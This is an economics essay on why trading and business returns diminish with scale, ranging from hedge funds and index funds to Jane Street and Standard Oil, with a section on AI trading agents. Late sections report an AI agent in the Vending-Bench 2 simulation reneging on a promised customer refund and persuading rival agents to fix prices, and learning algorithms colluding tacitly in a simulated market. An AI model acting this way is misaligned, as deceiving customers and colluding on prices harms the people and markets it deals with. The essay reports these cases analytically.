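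Amaranth Advisors, an American hedge fund, made very large bets on natural gas prices in 2006. *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a US Senate subcommittee report, says the fund at times held 40% of all outstanding contracts for the coming winter on the main New York exchange. In late July it held more than 80,000 contracts for January 2007 alone, equivalent to all the gas American households used that month. When prices turned against the fund in September, there was no trader of comparable size to buy its contracts near the market price. It lost about $6 billion and had to hand its remaining energy positions to JPMorgan Chase and the investment firm Citadel.

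Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, grew in a way that looked like increasing returns. According to a 2022 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, its capital rose from about $1.5 billion in March 2020 to more than $36 billion a year later, and its total positions rose from $10 billion to $160 billion. It held most of these positions through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gain in a share's price and usually buys the share to cover that payment. The regulator alleged that Archegos's own demand drove prices up. Higher prices raised its wealth on paper, which it used to take larger positions.

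This worked only while Archegos kept buying. In March 2021 several of its largest holdings fell, and its banks demanded cash it didn't have, then sold the shares themselves, competing with one another. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion, according to the report its board commissioned. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

Both firms had borrowed heavily, directly or through contracts, so they couldn't choose when to sell. A fund with $5 of positions for every $1 of its own money loses a quarter of that money when prices fall by 5%, and it may have to sell while they are still falling. An agent with no debts could wait, or sell a little at a time over months, unless it needed the money soon, for instance to buy chips before a rival did.

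## What do the largest investment funds show?

A large order moves the price against the buyer, but a growing fund can spread its money over shares in more companies, so its returns needn't fall as quickly as the cost of a single order rises. Mutual funds offer a good test because American ones publish both their size and their returns. These funds pool the savings of many people, who can usually join or leave on any working day. Most of the research covers active funds, whose managers choose investments to try to beat the market. Index funds instead hold shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies.

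### Skill that shows up as size

On average, active funds don't beat the market after fees, and a fund that did well last year is little more likely than others to do well this year. Investors still move their money into last year's winners. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that this pattern would arise if most managers were skilled and investors behaved sensibly. Many economists had concluded that good results were mostly luck.

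In one model of investment funds, a manager has an edge, but the costs of research and trading rise faster than the fund's size. Investors put money into funds they expect to beat the market and withdraw it from funds they expect to fall short. A skilled manager's fund therefore grows until investors no longer expect it to beat the market.

Suppose a manager has the same edge and costs as the trader with a capacity of $100 million, and charges investors 1.5% a year. At $100 million, the fund earns 5% above the market before fees and 3.5% after them, so more investors join. The manager keeps $100 million in the strategy and puts the rest in an index fund, where it earns nothing above the market but investors still pay the fee on it. Investors stop adding money when the fund reaches $333 million, because the fees then equal the $5 million of trading profit. The table compares this manager with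 two others who have the same costs but a different edge.

| Edge on the first dollar | Money in the strategy | Total fund size | Yearly fees | Investors' return above the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50m | $83m | $1.25m | 0% |
| 10% | $100m | $333m | $5m | 0% |
| 20% | $200m | $1,333m | $20m | 0% |

Investors earn the same returns with all three managers, even though the managers differ in skill. The more skilled managers run larger funds, and a manager with twice the edge runs a fund four times as large. (Under the square-root law for trading costs, it would be eight times as large.) The managers keep the whole profit because skill is scarce while investors' money is plentiful.

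Nobody in Berk and Green's model knows at the start how skilled a manager is, so investors learn from results. Berk and Green chose the model's values to match how quickly real funds attract money and how many survive. With these values, a new fund that beats its benchmark by 10 percentage points in its first year grows by about 63%. The same result in its tenth year makes it grow by only about 34%, because investors already have nine years of evidence. The values also imply that the average manager has an edge of 6.5% a year on the first dollar, and that about 80% of managers can beat their fees on it. These two estimates depend on the model being right, because nobody has observed how managers perform on those first dollars.

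*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (Farnsworth, 2025) argues that Berk and Green's model also has a flaw, because it accounts incorrectly for how a fund drifts away from its best size whenever its investments gain or lose value. In Farnsworth's alternative model, managers claim to spot good investments using public information, and investors judge them against competing managers as well as a benchmark. This model also reproduces the way money follows performance, so we can't infer from the flows alone that size erodes returns.

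### Does growth reduce a fund's returns?

Comparing large funds with small ones is misleading because better managers attract more money, and their skill can hide any harm that size does to returns. Comparing each fund with itself at different sizes avoids this problem but makes size look harmful even if it isn't. A fund grows after a lucky year, and its returns then fall on average because the luck doesn't last.

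In *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2014) avoided both problems by predicting each fund's size from its earlier sizes alone, so that a lucky return couldn't distort the comparison. In data on 3,126 American funds, an extra $100 million lowered a fund's returns by about 0.025 percentage points a year, which was not distinguishable from zero. The margin of error included a loss four times as large, as well as a small gain. When they tested the method on simulated funds whose returns fell with size, it detected one of the simulated effects only about 20% of the time.

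They found a much clearer effect for active funds as a group. When these funds' combined share of the US stock market rose by one percentage point, the typical fund's annual return fell by almost 0.4 percentage points. The effect was stronger for funds that traded a lot or made volatile bets. Active funds held 2.4% of the market at the start of 1979 and 16.8% at the end of 2011. Over the same period, the average manager's estimated skill rose from 0.24% to 0.42% a month, yet returns showed no upward trend. New funds tended to be more skilled than old ones, and every fund had to compete with them. A fund's advantage can therefore shrink even if the fund stays the same size, because competitors arrive with similar ideas.

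Later papers dispute both results. *Informative fund size, managerial skill, and investor rationality* (Zhu, 2018) refined the method and found a significant loss as individual funds grew. *Scale and Performance in Active Management are Not Negatively Related* (Adams, Hayunga and Mansi, 2022) attributed the group effect to errors in 168 of 332,516 observations and found no such effect after 2001. Pástor, Stambaugh and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management* (2021). They saw no reason to exclude the Growth Fund of America, the largest active fund in the country, which accounted for half of the 168 observations. Further cleaning removed about 3% of their data and barely changed the results. The group effect also remained when they dropped the most extreme quarter of returns. They were defending their own work, but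 these checks make data errors an unlikely explanation.

*How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2021) compares funds just above and just below the cutoff for five stars, the highest rating that the research firm Morningstar awards for past performance. The two groups have almost the same record, but investors prefer five-star funds, which received about 6% more new money over the next two years. This difference had almost nothing to do with skill, and Reuter and Zitzewitz found that the extra money had no detectable effect on returns.

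### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure growth. An extra $100 million is an increase of almost 40% for the median fund in Pastor and colleagues' data, but less than 0.1% for the Growth Fund of America, which had over $270 billion in 2021. A method that assumes the extra $100 million lowers both funds' returns equally will find a small effect if giant funds are doing reasonably well. Estimates based on percentage growth fit the data slightly better and show much larger losses. Among 3,066 active American funds between 1991 and 2014, growth of 1% lowered the average fund's return by about 0.004 percentage points a month. If that rate held throughout, doubling in size would reduce a fund's annual return by more than 3 percentage points.

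The star ratings, however, test only a small amount of growth. If growth of 1% lowers a fund's return by 0.004 percentage points a month, growth of 6% lowers it by about 0.3 percentage points a year. In Berk and Green's model, a manager who put the extra 6% in an index fund would lower the return by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Reuter and Zitzewitz consider their estimates precise enough to rule out size as the reason good performance doesn't last. That is a serious objection to Berk and Green's account of typical funds, but it is little evidence about a fund that grows a hundredfold.

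Investors' decisions also make the effect of size on returns hard to detect. If investors always moved the right amount of money, every fund would have the same expected return after fees, whatever its size. Pástor and colleagues point out that the flows in Berk and Green's model remove much of the variation that researchers need to measure the effect. Researchers can see it only when investors misjudge a manager and make the fund too large or too small.

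Funds also vary widely in how much growth hurts their returns. Estimates for the middle half of funds span a range more than four times as wide as the median estimate, although some of that spread is statistical noise. Among funds with similar skill, style and age, those that growth hurts most are typically 86% smaller than those it hurts least. In a simulation built to match the real market, differences in how well strategies scale accounted for at least 58% of the variation in fund size. A large fund's size may therefore reflect a strategy that can absorb a lot of money as much as an exceptional manager.

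How a fund is managed can also change its capacity. In *Crowding*, Harvey, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that growth hurt funds less if a team managed them, and estimated that switching from one manager to a team raised a fund's capacity by 25% to 53%. Growth hurt teams least when their members had different investment experience, probably because they had more ideas to invest in, but differences in what members had studied had no effect. Growth also hurt funds less if they followed systematic rules instead of relying on managers' individual judgments.

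These estimates roughly indicate the exponent *a* in the growth equation. If a fund's yearly return falls by about 0.05 percentage points when the fund grows by 1%, then a fund with a total return of 10% a year behaves as if *a* were about 0.5. An agent with an exponent that low would stop gaining on the rest of the world while it was still small. But a fund earning 50% a year with the same loss would behave as if *a* were about 0.9, so the average fund's exponent may not apply to a much more capable investor.

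### A fund that beat the market for decades

Medallion is the best-known fund of Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Before fees, it gained an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020). Its fees rose to 5% of assets and 44% of profits. After fees, it returned almost 40% a year from 1988 to 2023, according to *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024).

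Simons believed that Medallion's methods would stop working if the fund became too large. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005, and returned profits every year. Between 2010 and 2018, Medallion earned more than 29% after fees every year, yet its assets stayed at about $10 billion.

At 40% a year with no cap, $10 billion would have grown to $8.4 trillion after 20 years. With all profits paid out, the owners would instead have received $4 billion a year, or $80 billion in total. If they had reinvested those payouts elsewhere at 7% a year, they would have had about $164 billion, only 2% of $8.4 trillion.

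The fund could not have grown to $8.4 trillion, because it would have had to find far larger profits each year, reaching $2.4 trillion in the twentieth year. The imaginary day trader who knew the direction of every share's next move could make about $600 million a day, or $150 billion a year. Even that trader could sustain returns of 40% a year only until the fund reached about $375 billion, in less than 11 years. This estimate covers only shares, and Medallion also traded bonds and commodities, but those markets would have to be many times more profitable than shares to make up the difference.

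Medallion's style of trading makes a low limit plausible. Whyte describes a fund that holds thousands of positions, some for as long as a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former head of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. If a share moves by 1.6% on an average day and gains and losses are equally large, a trader who is right that often earns an average of about 0.024% per trade. Buying 1% of a day's volume in such a share would push the price up by about seven times as much. Medallion may have earned more per trade than this, because some of its positions lasted longer than a day, but when the average gain is this small, a large order can easily move the price enough to wipe it out.

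The payouts are better evidence of a limit than the returns are. After 2005, the people deciding how much to keep in the fund worked for the firm that ran it and knew its results better than anyone else. If another $10 billion would also have earned 40%, they would have had good reason to leave their profits invested. They took the money out, which suggests that the next dollar would have earned much less than the average. Campbell Harvey, who co-wrote *Crowding*, likewise told Whyte that Renaissance had been "extremely disciplined in not taking on too much money".

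Renaissance's larger public funds did much worse than Medallion. Whyte reports that Medallion gained 76% in 2018, while two public funds gained 8.5% and 3.2%. Oster and Burton report that Medallion also gained 76% in 2020, when the public funds had double-digit losses. The contrast suggests that even Renaissance couldn't apply the same edge to much more money. It doesn't prove this, because the public funds used different strategies and employees had a reason to save their best ideas for the fund they owned.

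Medallion also suggests that competition does not always destroy an edge quickly. Many firms tried to copy it and failed. Harvey thinks low staff turnover helped keep its methods secret, though he expects others to work them out eventually. A hedge fund consultant who spoke to Whyte compared Medallion to a technology business, which needs only modest capital and gets a bigger edge by spending more on researchers, computers and data. An AI might likewise gain more from extra computing power than from extra money. Until it raised its capacity, though, its profits would add up but not compound at the original rate. A 66% return on $10 billion would earn Medallion $6.6 billion a year before fees, and trading firms such as Jane Street have since made several times as much.

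### Large hedge funds in 2026

Recent results don't show a general penalty for size. The 100 largest hedge funds, which manage about $3.2 trillion, returned 6.0% after fees in the first half of 2026, according to Randall (2026), in *Top 100 global hedge funds lag broader sector in H1 2026*. An index of more than 3,500 funds returned 7.0%. But the difference depended on the strategy:

| Strategy, first half of 2026 | Largest funds | All funds |
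|---|---|---|
| Betting on some shares and against others | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Exploiting small price differences between related assets | 2.9% | 5.4% |

In the first of these strategies, the largest funds also did better in 2025, returning 21.4% against 14.8%. Canoe Intelligence, the data firm behind these figures, attributes the smaller funds' lead in the other strategy to speed, because large firms have more layers of approval. That fits the idea that size hurts most when opportunities are small and brief. But six months of returns can't establish it, and the comparison separates the effects of size and skill no better than a simple comparison of mutual funds does.

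The case of Walleye Capital, a hedge fund firm that runs many strategies at once, is weak evidence of a limit on size. *Walleye Capital Plans to Return About $2 Billion to Clients* (HedgeCo.Net, November 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg story, reports that the firm would shrink its hedge fund assets to about $10 billion. Those assets had stood at about $4 billion at the end of 2023. Renaissance returned Medallion's profits while the strategy was working, but Walleye had just lost 5.9% in October, its worst month since March 2020, and was down 6.8% for the year. It had parted with its head of equities and many of its stock pickers, and its chief investment officer conceded that it had no advantage in the usual way of running such teams. Rapid growth may have contributed, but so may poor stock picking and the losses that hit several rivals with similar technology holdings that month.

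### Index funds and their votes

Index funds have grown far larger than any of these hedge funds. Vanguard and BlackRock, the two largest index fund providers, each manage more than $10 trillion, although much of BlackRock's total is not in index funds. Some of their funds charge as little as 0.03% a year.

Index funds can grow this large because they don't try to beat the market. An index fund holds shares in proportion to each company's market value, so when a share price rises, the value of the fund's holding rises with it and the manager doesn't need to trade. New money is spread across hundreds of companies, mostly the largest ones, whose shares are easiest to buy. Other traders have little reason to suspect that the manager has private information and raise their prices, as they would for the insider in Kyle's model. An index fund's size also doesn't mean that it once impressed investors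 with its performance, as an active fund's size does, according to an article on the fund-size debate from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

An index manager that charges 0.05% on $10 trillion collects $5 billion a year. Medallion would make more than that before fees in an average year, with a thousandth of the money. But the index manager also controls votes at the meetings where shareholders elect company directors. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), by the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and projected that the share could reach 40% within two decades.

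These votes can decide who sits on a company's board. In 2021 an investment firm called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board against the company's wishes. All three large index managers voted for some of Engine No. 1's candidates. Those votes gave the index managers more power at ExxonMobil than Medallion could have bought on the stock market with its profits.

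Scale therefore limits excess returns much more than it limits ownership. Investors can beat the market only at one another's expense, but this does not prevent one investor from owning a large part of it. An agent that could no longer beat the market could put its profits in index funds and keep growing at the market's rate. If it reinvested all its dividends while other shareholders spent some of theirs, its share of the market would slowly rise.

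Index managers, however, grew by persuading millions of people to entrust them with their savings, which is much faster than reinvesting their own profits. Those clients own the money and can withdraw it, and BlackRock and Vanguard have begun to let some of them choose how to vote. Bebchuk and Hirst have also argued that index managers have strong incentives to defer to company executives. An AI that managed other people's savings could gain shareholder votes this way without beating the market, but it might lose those votes if it used them in ways its clients disliked.

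## How much have trading algorithms and AI agents earned?

Computers have traded faster than people can for decades, so the profits of the firms that own them give some idea of what a superhuman ability is worth. Speed is a narrower ability than general intelligence, but economists have estimated its value in trading.

### What superhuman speed is worth

When the price of a contract tied to the S&P 500 jumps in Chicago, offers to buy or sell related assets in other cities are briefly out of date. A fast trader can accept those offers before their owners cancel them. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Everyone can see the new price, so the profit goes to whoever reacts first.

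Most market data leave out traders who react too late, because their orders fail. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies during nine weeks of 2015. This let them identify the losers of each race to trade as well as the winner. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), whereas a person needs about 200,000 microseconds to react to a flash of light. In about 4% of races, the loser's message arrived first, but random delays inside the exchange's computers meant the winner's was processed before it.

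Races made up about 22% of all trading in these shares, but the average race was worth only about £2, and about one in five was unprofitable. At 537 races a day per company, that comes to about £27 million a year across 100 companies and 250 trading days. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across all the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so even the fastest firms often lost to one another. They also had to pay for microwave links, undersea cables and specialised hardware out of their winnings.

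The prize in each race depends on how far out of date the offers are and how many shares they cover. So an AI that reacted a thousand times faster than any rival would win more races, but it would earn no more from each. If it won all of them, it would make about $5 billion a year, and it couldn't increase that sum by reinvesting it. This corresponds to *a* = 0 in the growth equation.

The $5 billion estimate depends on what counts as a race. When Aquilina and colleagues included attempts up to 3 milliseconds apart, races made up 44% of trading instead of 22%. The estimate also covers only shares, and only contests decided by speed alone.

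Even this prize exists only because exchanges have a rule of processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival. If they collected orders for a fraction of a second and filled them together at a single price, a lead of a few microseconds would be worth almost nothing. According to Aquilina and colleagues, ending the races this way would lower investors' trading costs by 17%, which gives them a reason to want the change.

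### Jane Street's record years

Jane Street, a market maker founded in New York in 2000, has earned far more than that. It had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 with 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That was 11% more than its nearest rival, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and about $11 million per employee. In the first quarter of 2026, its trading revenue was $16.1 billion, up more than 40% on a year earlier, and its profit was $10.3 billion, as Sen reported for Reuters.

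Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) point out in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that the total for 2025 includes gains on long-term investments as well as ordinary trading. Jane Street was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Sen writes that a jump in the value of such stakes also raised the first-quarter total. The published totals don't separate these gains from the rest.

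The risks of the longer-term bets became clear in July 2026, when Jane Street lost about $15 billion. *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) attributes the whole loss to the firm's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI companies. Doherty and colleagues attribute only part of the loss to the fund, and also cite bad bets on Asian shares. Hedgeweek's fuller account, *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures sees Jane Street take $15bn*, supports the second version and adds that many of the Asian holdings had been among Jane Street's best trades in the second quarter. The July loss therefore reversed some of the gains behind that quarter's strong results. The firm had bought options that would pay out in a sudden crash, but they gave less protection because AI shares fell gradually over the month.

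Hedgeweek also reports that the loss left revenue for the year about 25% below its peak in late June. That implies a peak of around $60 billion, and therefore second-quarter revenue of more than $40 billion, which is more than in the whole of 2025. Two rivals also did well:

| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Trading revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6bn | more than $40bn by mid-August |
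| Hudson River Trading | $12.3bn | $11.4bn in the second quarter alone |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2bn | more than $15bn by the end of September |

Jane Street's total revenue can keep rising even if the returns on everything it trades diminish, because it keeps adding markets and strategies, each with its own capacity. Its revenue in 2025 was about eight times the value of all the world's latency races, and six times what Medallion would earn before fees in an average year. 金融界's *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, describes how the firm started with certificates that let Americans trade foreign shares, moved into exchange-traded funds, and then spread to many kinds of assets worldwide. It now trades on more than 200 venues, including some in India, where the market regulator has accused it of manipulation. It has also added strategies that hold positions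 for minutes or days, and others that hold them for much longer and tie up more capital.

New markets are probably only part of the explanation. After the July loss, Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, told staff that the firm's short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever". He had an obvious reason to reassure them, but rivals' results support his claim. Hudson River's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than four times its level a year earlier, and revenue at Citadel Securities more than tripled to $7.3 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*.

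When several competitors grow that much at once, the cause is probably something they share. The press reports attribute the growth to volatile markets, in a year of war in Iran and large swings in AI shares. The square-root law gives a rough idea of why volatility would help. If prices move twice as much and a trader's edge doubles with them, the most profitable order stays the same size but earns twice as much. If trading volume also doubles, the profit is four times the original, even though the trader is no more skilled and its rivals are no weaker.

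These gains can disappear just as fast when markets calm. Citadel Securities' net trading revenue grew 25% in 2025, from $9.7 billion to the $12.2 billion reported in Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was $3.4 billion, less than half the second quarter's total, according to *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報). That was still 29% more than a year earlier.

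Jane Street is therefore weak evidence that a single strategy can grow without limit, but good evidence that a firm can work around such limits for a long time. A firm that grows by 40% a year is still gaining quickly on a world economy that grows by 3%. But the sums are still small by comparison, as the three firms together took in about $64 billion in 2025, before paying staff and other costs. That is less than half the $150 billion a year that the imaginary day trader could earn from shares alone, and under 0.02% of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital.

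### Why profits shrink as traders improve

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, explains why trading profits never disappear completely but are hard to keep. Research costs money. If prices already reflected everything research could reveal, a trader who paid for it would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for research and prices would stop reflecting its findings. In the paper's model, traders buy information until the extra profit from it only just covers its cost, which leaves prices slightly wrong.

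We can see how fast competition erodes an edge by putting several insiders with the same information into Kyle's model. If there are *n* of them, each earns

`π(n) = 2 × π(1) / ((n + 1) × n^(1/2))`

where *π(1)* is what a single insider would make. The table sets this at $100 million a year.

| Insiders | Profit of each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $100m |
| 2 | $47m | $94m |
| 4 | $20m | $80m |
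| 11 | $5.0m | $55m |
| 33 | $1.0m | $34m |
| 100 | $0.2m | $20m |

When a second insider starts competing with the first, the first loses more than half of its profit. Each insider ignores the losses it causes the other by moving the price, so together they trade more than a single insider would and reveal more of what they know.

Suppose the necessary research costs each firm $5 million a year, and at most eleven firms can cover that cost. If AI cuts the cost to $1 million for every firm, the number of firms rises to 33 and their combined trading profit falls from $55 million to $34 million. After paying for research, firms earn almost nothing in either case. Most of the benefit of the cheaper research goes to the people they trade with, who get more accurate prices.

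A powerful trading AI would be in the first row only while nobody else had a comparable system. That supports Mollick's view that a laboratory would want to keep such a system to itself, but secrecy would help only until another laboratory built one. Trading firms are already competing in AI. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* reports that Hudson River's head of AI expects the firm's computing capacity to increase dramatically in 2027, and that its rivals are also spending heavily.

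### Simulated markets full of AI traders

Grossman and Stiglitz assumed that traders understand their market. Researchers have since studied AI traders that must learn about it by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated the market for ten American shares, using real data to estimate how other investors would respond to prices. Each AI trader learned how to split its wealth between a single share and a safe asset. The benchmark was a perfectly rational trader that knew exactly how the market worked. As this ideal trader gets richer, it puts a smaller fraction of its wealth into the share, because its own orders move the price more. The AI traders also learned to invest a smaller fraction as they got richer, but they reduced it by less than the ideal trader did.

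The AI traders did worse when there were many of them. A learning trader has to experiment, and its experiments move prices for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. The other AI traders then learn from misleading prices, and everyone's profits fall further below the benchmark. Gufler and colleagues warn that tests on historical data can exaggerate what AI trading would earn, because past prices don't react to the trader being tested. A more capable AI might learn with fewer experiments and avoid some of this loss, but its trades would still move prices, which limits the profits of even the ideal trader.

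*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, finds three forces that limit AI traders' profits. Humans have private information that the AIs lack. Sophisticated humans anticipate that AIs will learn from prices, so they trade less aggressively and reveal less of what they know. And AIs that learn from the same prices end up with the same strategy, so they buy and sell together and move prices against themselves. As the number of AI traders grows without limit, each one's profit falls to zero.

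The most sophisticated humans always beat the AIs in this model, but only because it assumes that AIs have no private information. An AI that could infer the results of a clinical trial from data about the participants would have a lot of private information. Crowding would still affect a superhuman trader, because a thousand copies of the same system would try to make the same trades and reduce one another's profits.

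Copies could avoid this if they cooperated. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) put several learning algorithms into an extended version of Kyle's model, where each knew the asset's true value. The algorithms couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less on their information than competitors should. This kept prices from adjusting and gave all of them higher profits.

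This happened in two ways. When prices were not very accurate and there was little random trading, the algorithms could detect from the price whether one of them had traded too much. A large deviation set off a period of aggressive trading that cut everyone's profits, so restraint was more profitable. With more random trading, they could no longer detect and punish deviations, but profits stayed high because of a flaw in how they learned. An algorithm that lost money when it tried trading aggressively would rarely try it again, even if the loss was bad luck. As a result, all the algorithms traded too cautiously, which raised their joint profits. This second mechanism requires them all to have this flaw, and a more sophisticated newcomer could presumably profit by trading more.

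Collusion can at most recover the profits that firms lose by competing. In the table, eleven firms that colluded perfectly would make $100 million between them instead of $55 million. That is the most a single insider could make from the same noise traders.

### Language-model agents with their own money

Agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have a much shorter record and have traded much smaller sums. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts in a public contest called Alpha Arena. The models could borrow to enlarge their bets. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's V3.1 about 5%. The other four had lost between 31% and 63%, with OpenAI's GPT-5 losing the most.

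With one short run per model and so much borrowing, luck could explain much of the ranking. The losses also had nothing to do with the size of the trades. By the square-root law, a $10,000 order for a stock that trades $1 billion a day would move the price by only about 0.005%, while a $100 million order would move it by about 0.5%. The contest tested whether the models had an edge at all, and most did not. Models have improved much since then, so the results are poor evidence of what an agent could earn at the end of 2026.

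Agents have made steadier progress at running a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, order stock and set prices. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

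Opus 4.6 multiplied its money sixteenfold in a year. At that rate, $500 would become more than $500 million in five years. But a single vending machine can sell only a limited amount, so if the agent had started with $500 million and the same machine, it would have gained roughly the same few thousand dollars. To keep growing at that rate, it would have to open more machines, and it would eventually run out of good places to put them.

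Some of its methods would also be risky outside a simulation. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. In a version of the test with competing machines, it wrote to the other agents and persuaded them to fix prices, whereas Dou, Goldstein and Ji's algorithms had colluded without communicating.

Real customers have been harder to deal with than simulated ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Employees talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. By December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking costs and customers had largely ended the loss-making weeks,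 and the business had expanded to New York and London. Employees still tricked the agents, which were trained to be helpful and tended to give customers what they asked for.

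## Why do monopolies stop growing?

Trading firms profit at the expense of other traders, so their opportunities run out as they grow. But a company that sells a product can become more efficient as it grows, and a few companies have taken almost all of a market. An AI agent that ran such a business might have increasing returns rather than the diminishing returns of a trading firm.

### How one company can take most of a market

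The simplest source of increasing returns is a fixed cost, which a company pays once no matter how much it sells. Suppose a program costs $1 billion to write and $1 to deliver to each customer. A company with 10 million customers spends an average of $101 per customer, and a company with 100 million spends $11. At a price of $20, the larger company makes $900 million and the smaller one loses $810 million.

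A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. A telephone network with 10 customers can connect 45 pairs of people, and one with 100 customers can connect 4,950. Most of those pairs will never call each other, so the network's value rises more slowly than the number of pairs. Still, a newcomer with better telephones has to persuade people to leave the network their friends use.

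Companies also get better at making things by making them, which economists call learning by doing. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. At that rate, a manufacturer that has built eight times as many aircraft as its rival needs about half as much labour for the next one.

Data can help a company keep growing. A search engine improves by recording which results people click on, and better results attract more users, who supply more clicks.

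But all four advantages grow more slowly as a company gets larger. Going from 10 million customers to 100 million saves the software company $90 per customer, but going from 100 million to a billion saves only $9 more. Each doubling of aircraft production takes twice as many aircraft as the last. The error in a statistical estimate typically falls with the square root of the amount of data, so nine times as much data reduces it to a third. Returns may therefore increase strongly while a company is small and only slightly once it is large.

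These advantages can leave one company, or a few, with most of the sales. *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share* (2017), by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, described "winner take most" competition, in which a few very profitable "superstar firms" gain market share. Their longer paper, *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, tested the idea with US census data on companies since 1982 and found that sales had become more concentrated within industries.

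This is good evidence that success in many industries has become more lopsided, but weaker evidence of increasing returns. Autor and colleagues propose that globalisation or new technology moves sales towards the companies that are already the most productive. As with large fortunes, the size of these companies may reflect a high *c*, so *a* needn't be above 1. The findings also concern shares of single industries, and a company that takes over its industry has to find somewhere else to grow.

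### Standard Oil's rise and decline

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mostly into kerosene for lamps. It began with roughly 10% of the American oil trade, according to Vernon's *The Standard Oil Story*. Control of Cleveland's refineries gave it about a third of the country's refining, and by 1878 it controlled around 90%, according to American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil*. The figures below for later years measure refinery capacity and come from *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966).

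| Year | Standard Oil's share of US refining |
|---|---|
| 1870 | about 10% |
| Early 1870s | about 33% |
| 1880 | 90–95% |
| 1884 | about 75% |
| 1899 | 82% |
| 1906 | 70% |
| 1911 | 64% |

Historians disagree about how much of Standard Oil's rise was fair. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, from a think tank that favours free markets, emphasises efficiency. Railways had high fixed costs, and Standard could fill whole trains and supply its own tank cars, so railways charged it less. A federal investigation in the 1900s instead blamed unfair railway discounts and Standard's abuse of its control over pipelines. On either account, Standard's size brought it advantages that smaller refiners couldn't get.

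The first limit was the size of the market. A company with 10% of a market can become ten times as large by taking share from others, but a company with 90% can grow by only 11%. After that it grows only as fast as its market does. American output of refined oil products rose about 8.5-fold between 1879 and 1909. If Standard Oil's share of output matched its share of capacity, its output rose about sixfold, so it became much larger even as its market share fell.

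Standard Oil also didn't grow much faster than the rest of the economy. Williamson and colleagues estimate that the whole oil industry's output was worth 1.25% of America's net national product in 1879 and 2% in 1909. If Standard's share of refining applied across the industry, the company accounted for about 1.2% of the national product in 1879 and about 1.3% in 1909.

Between 1882 and 1906, Standard Oil paid out about 65% of its earnings as dividends, and the families who owned most of it invested heavily in railways, gas, lighting and steel. Like Medallion's payouts, this is a sign of diminishing returns, although the families may simply have wanted to spread their risks.

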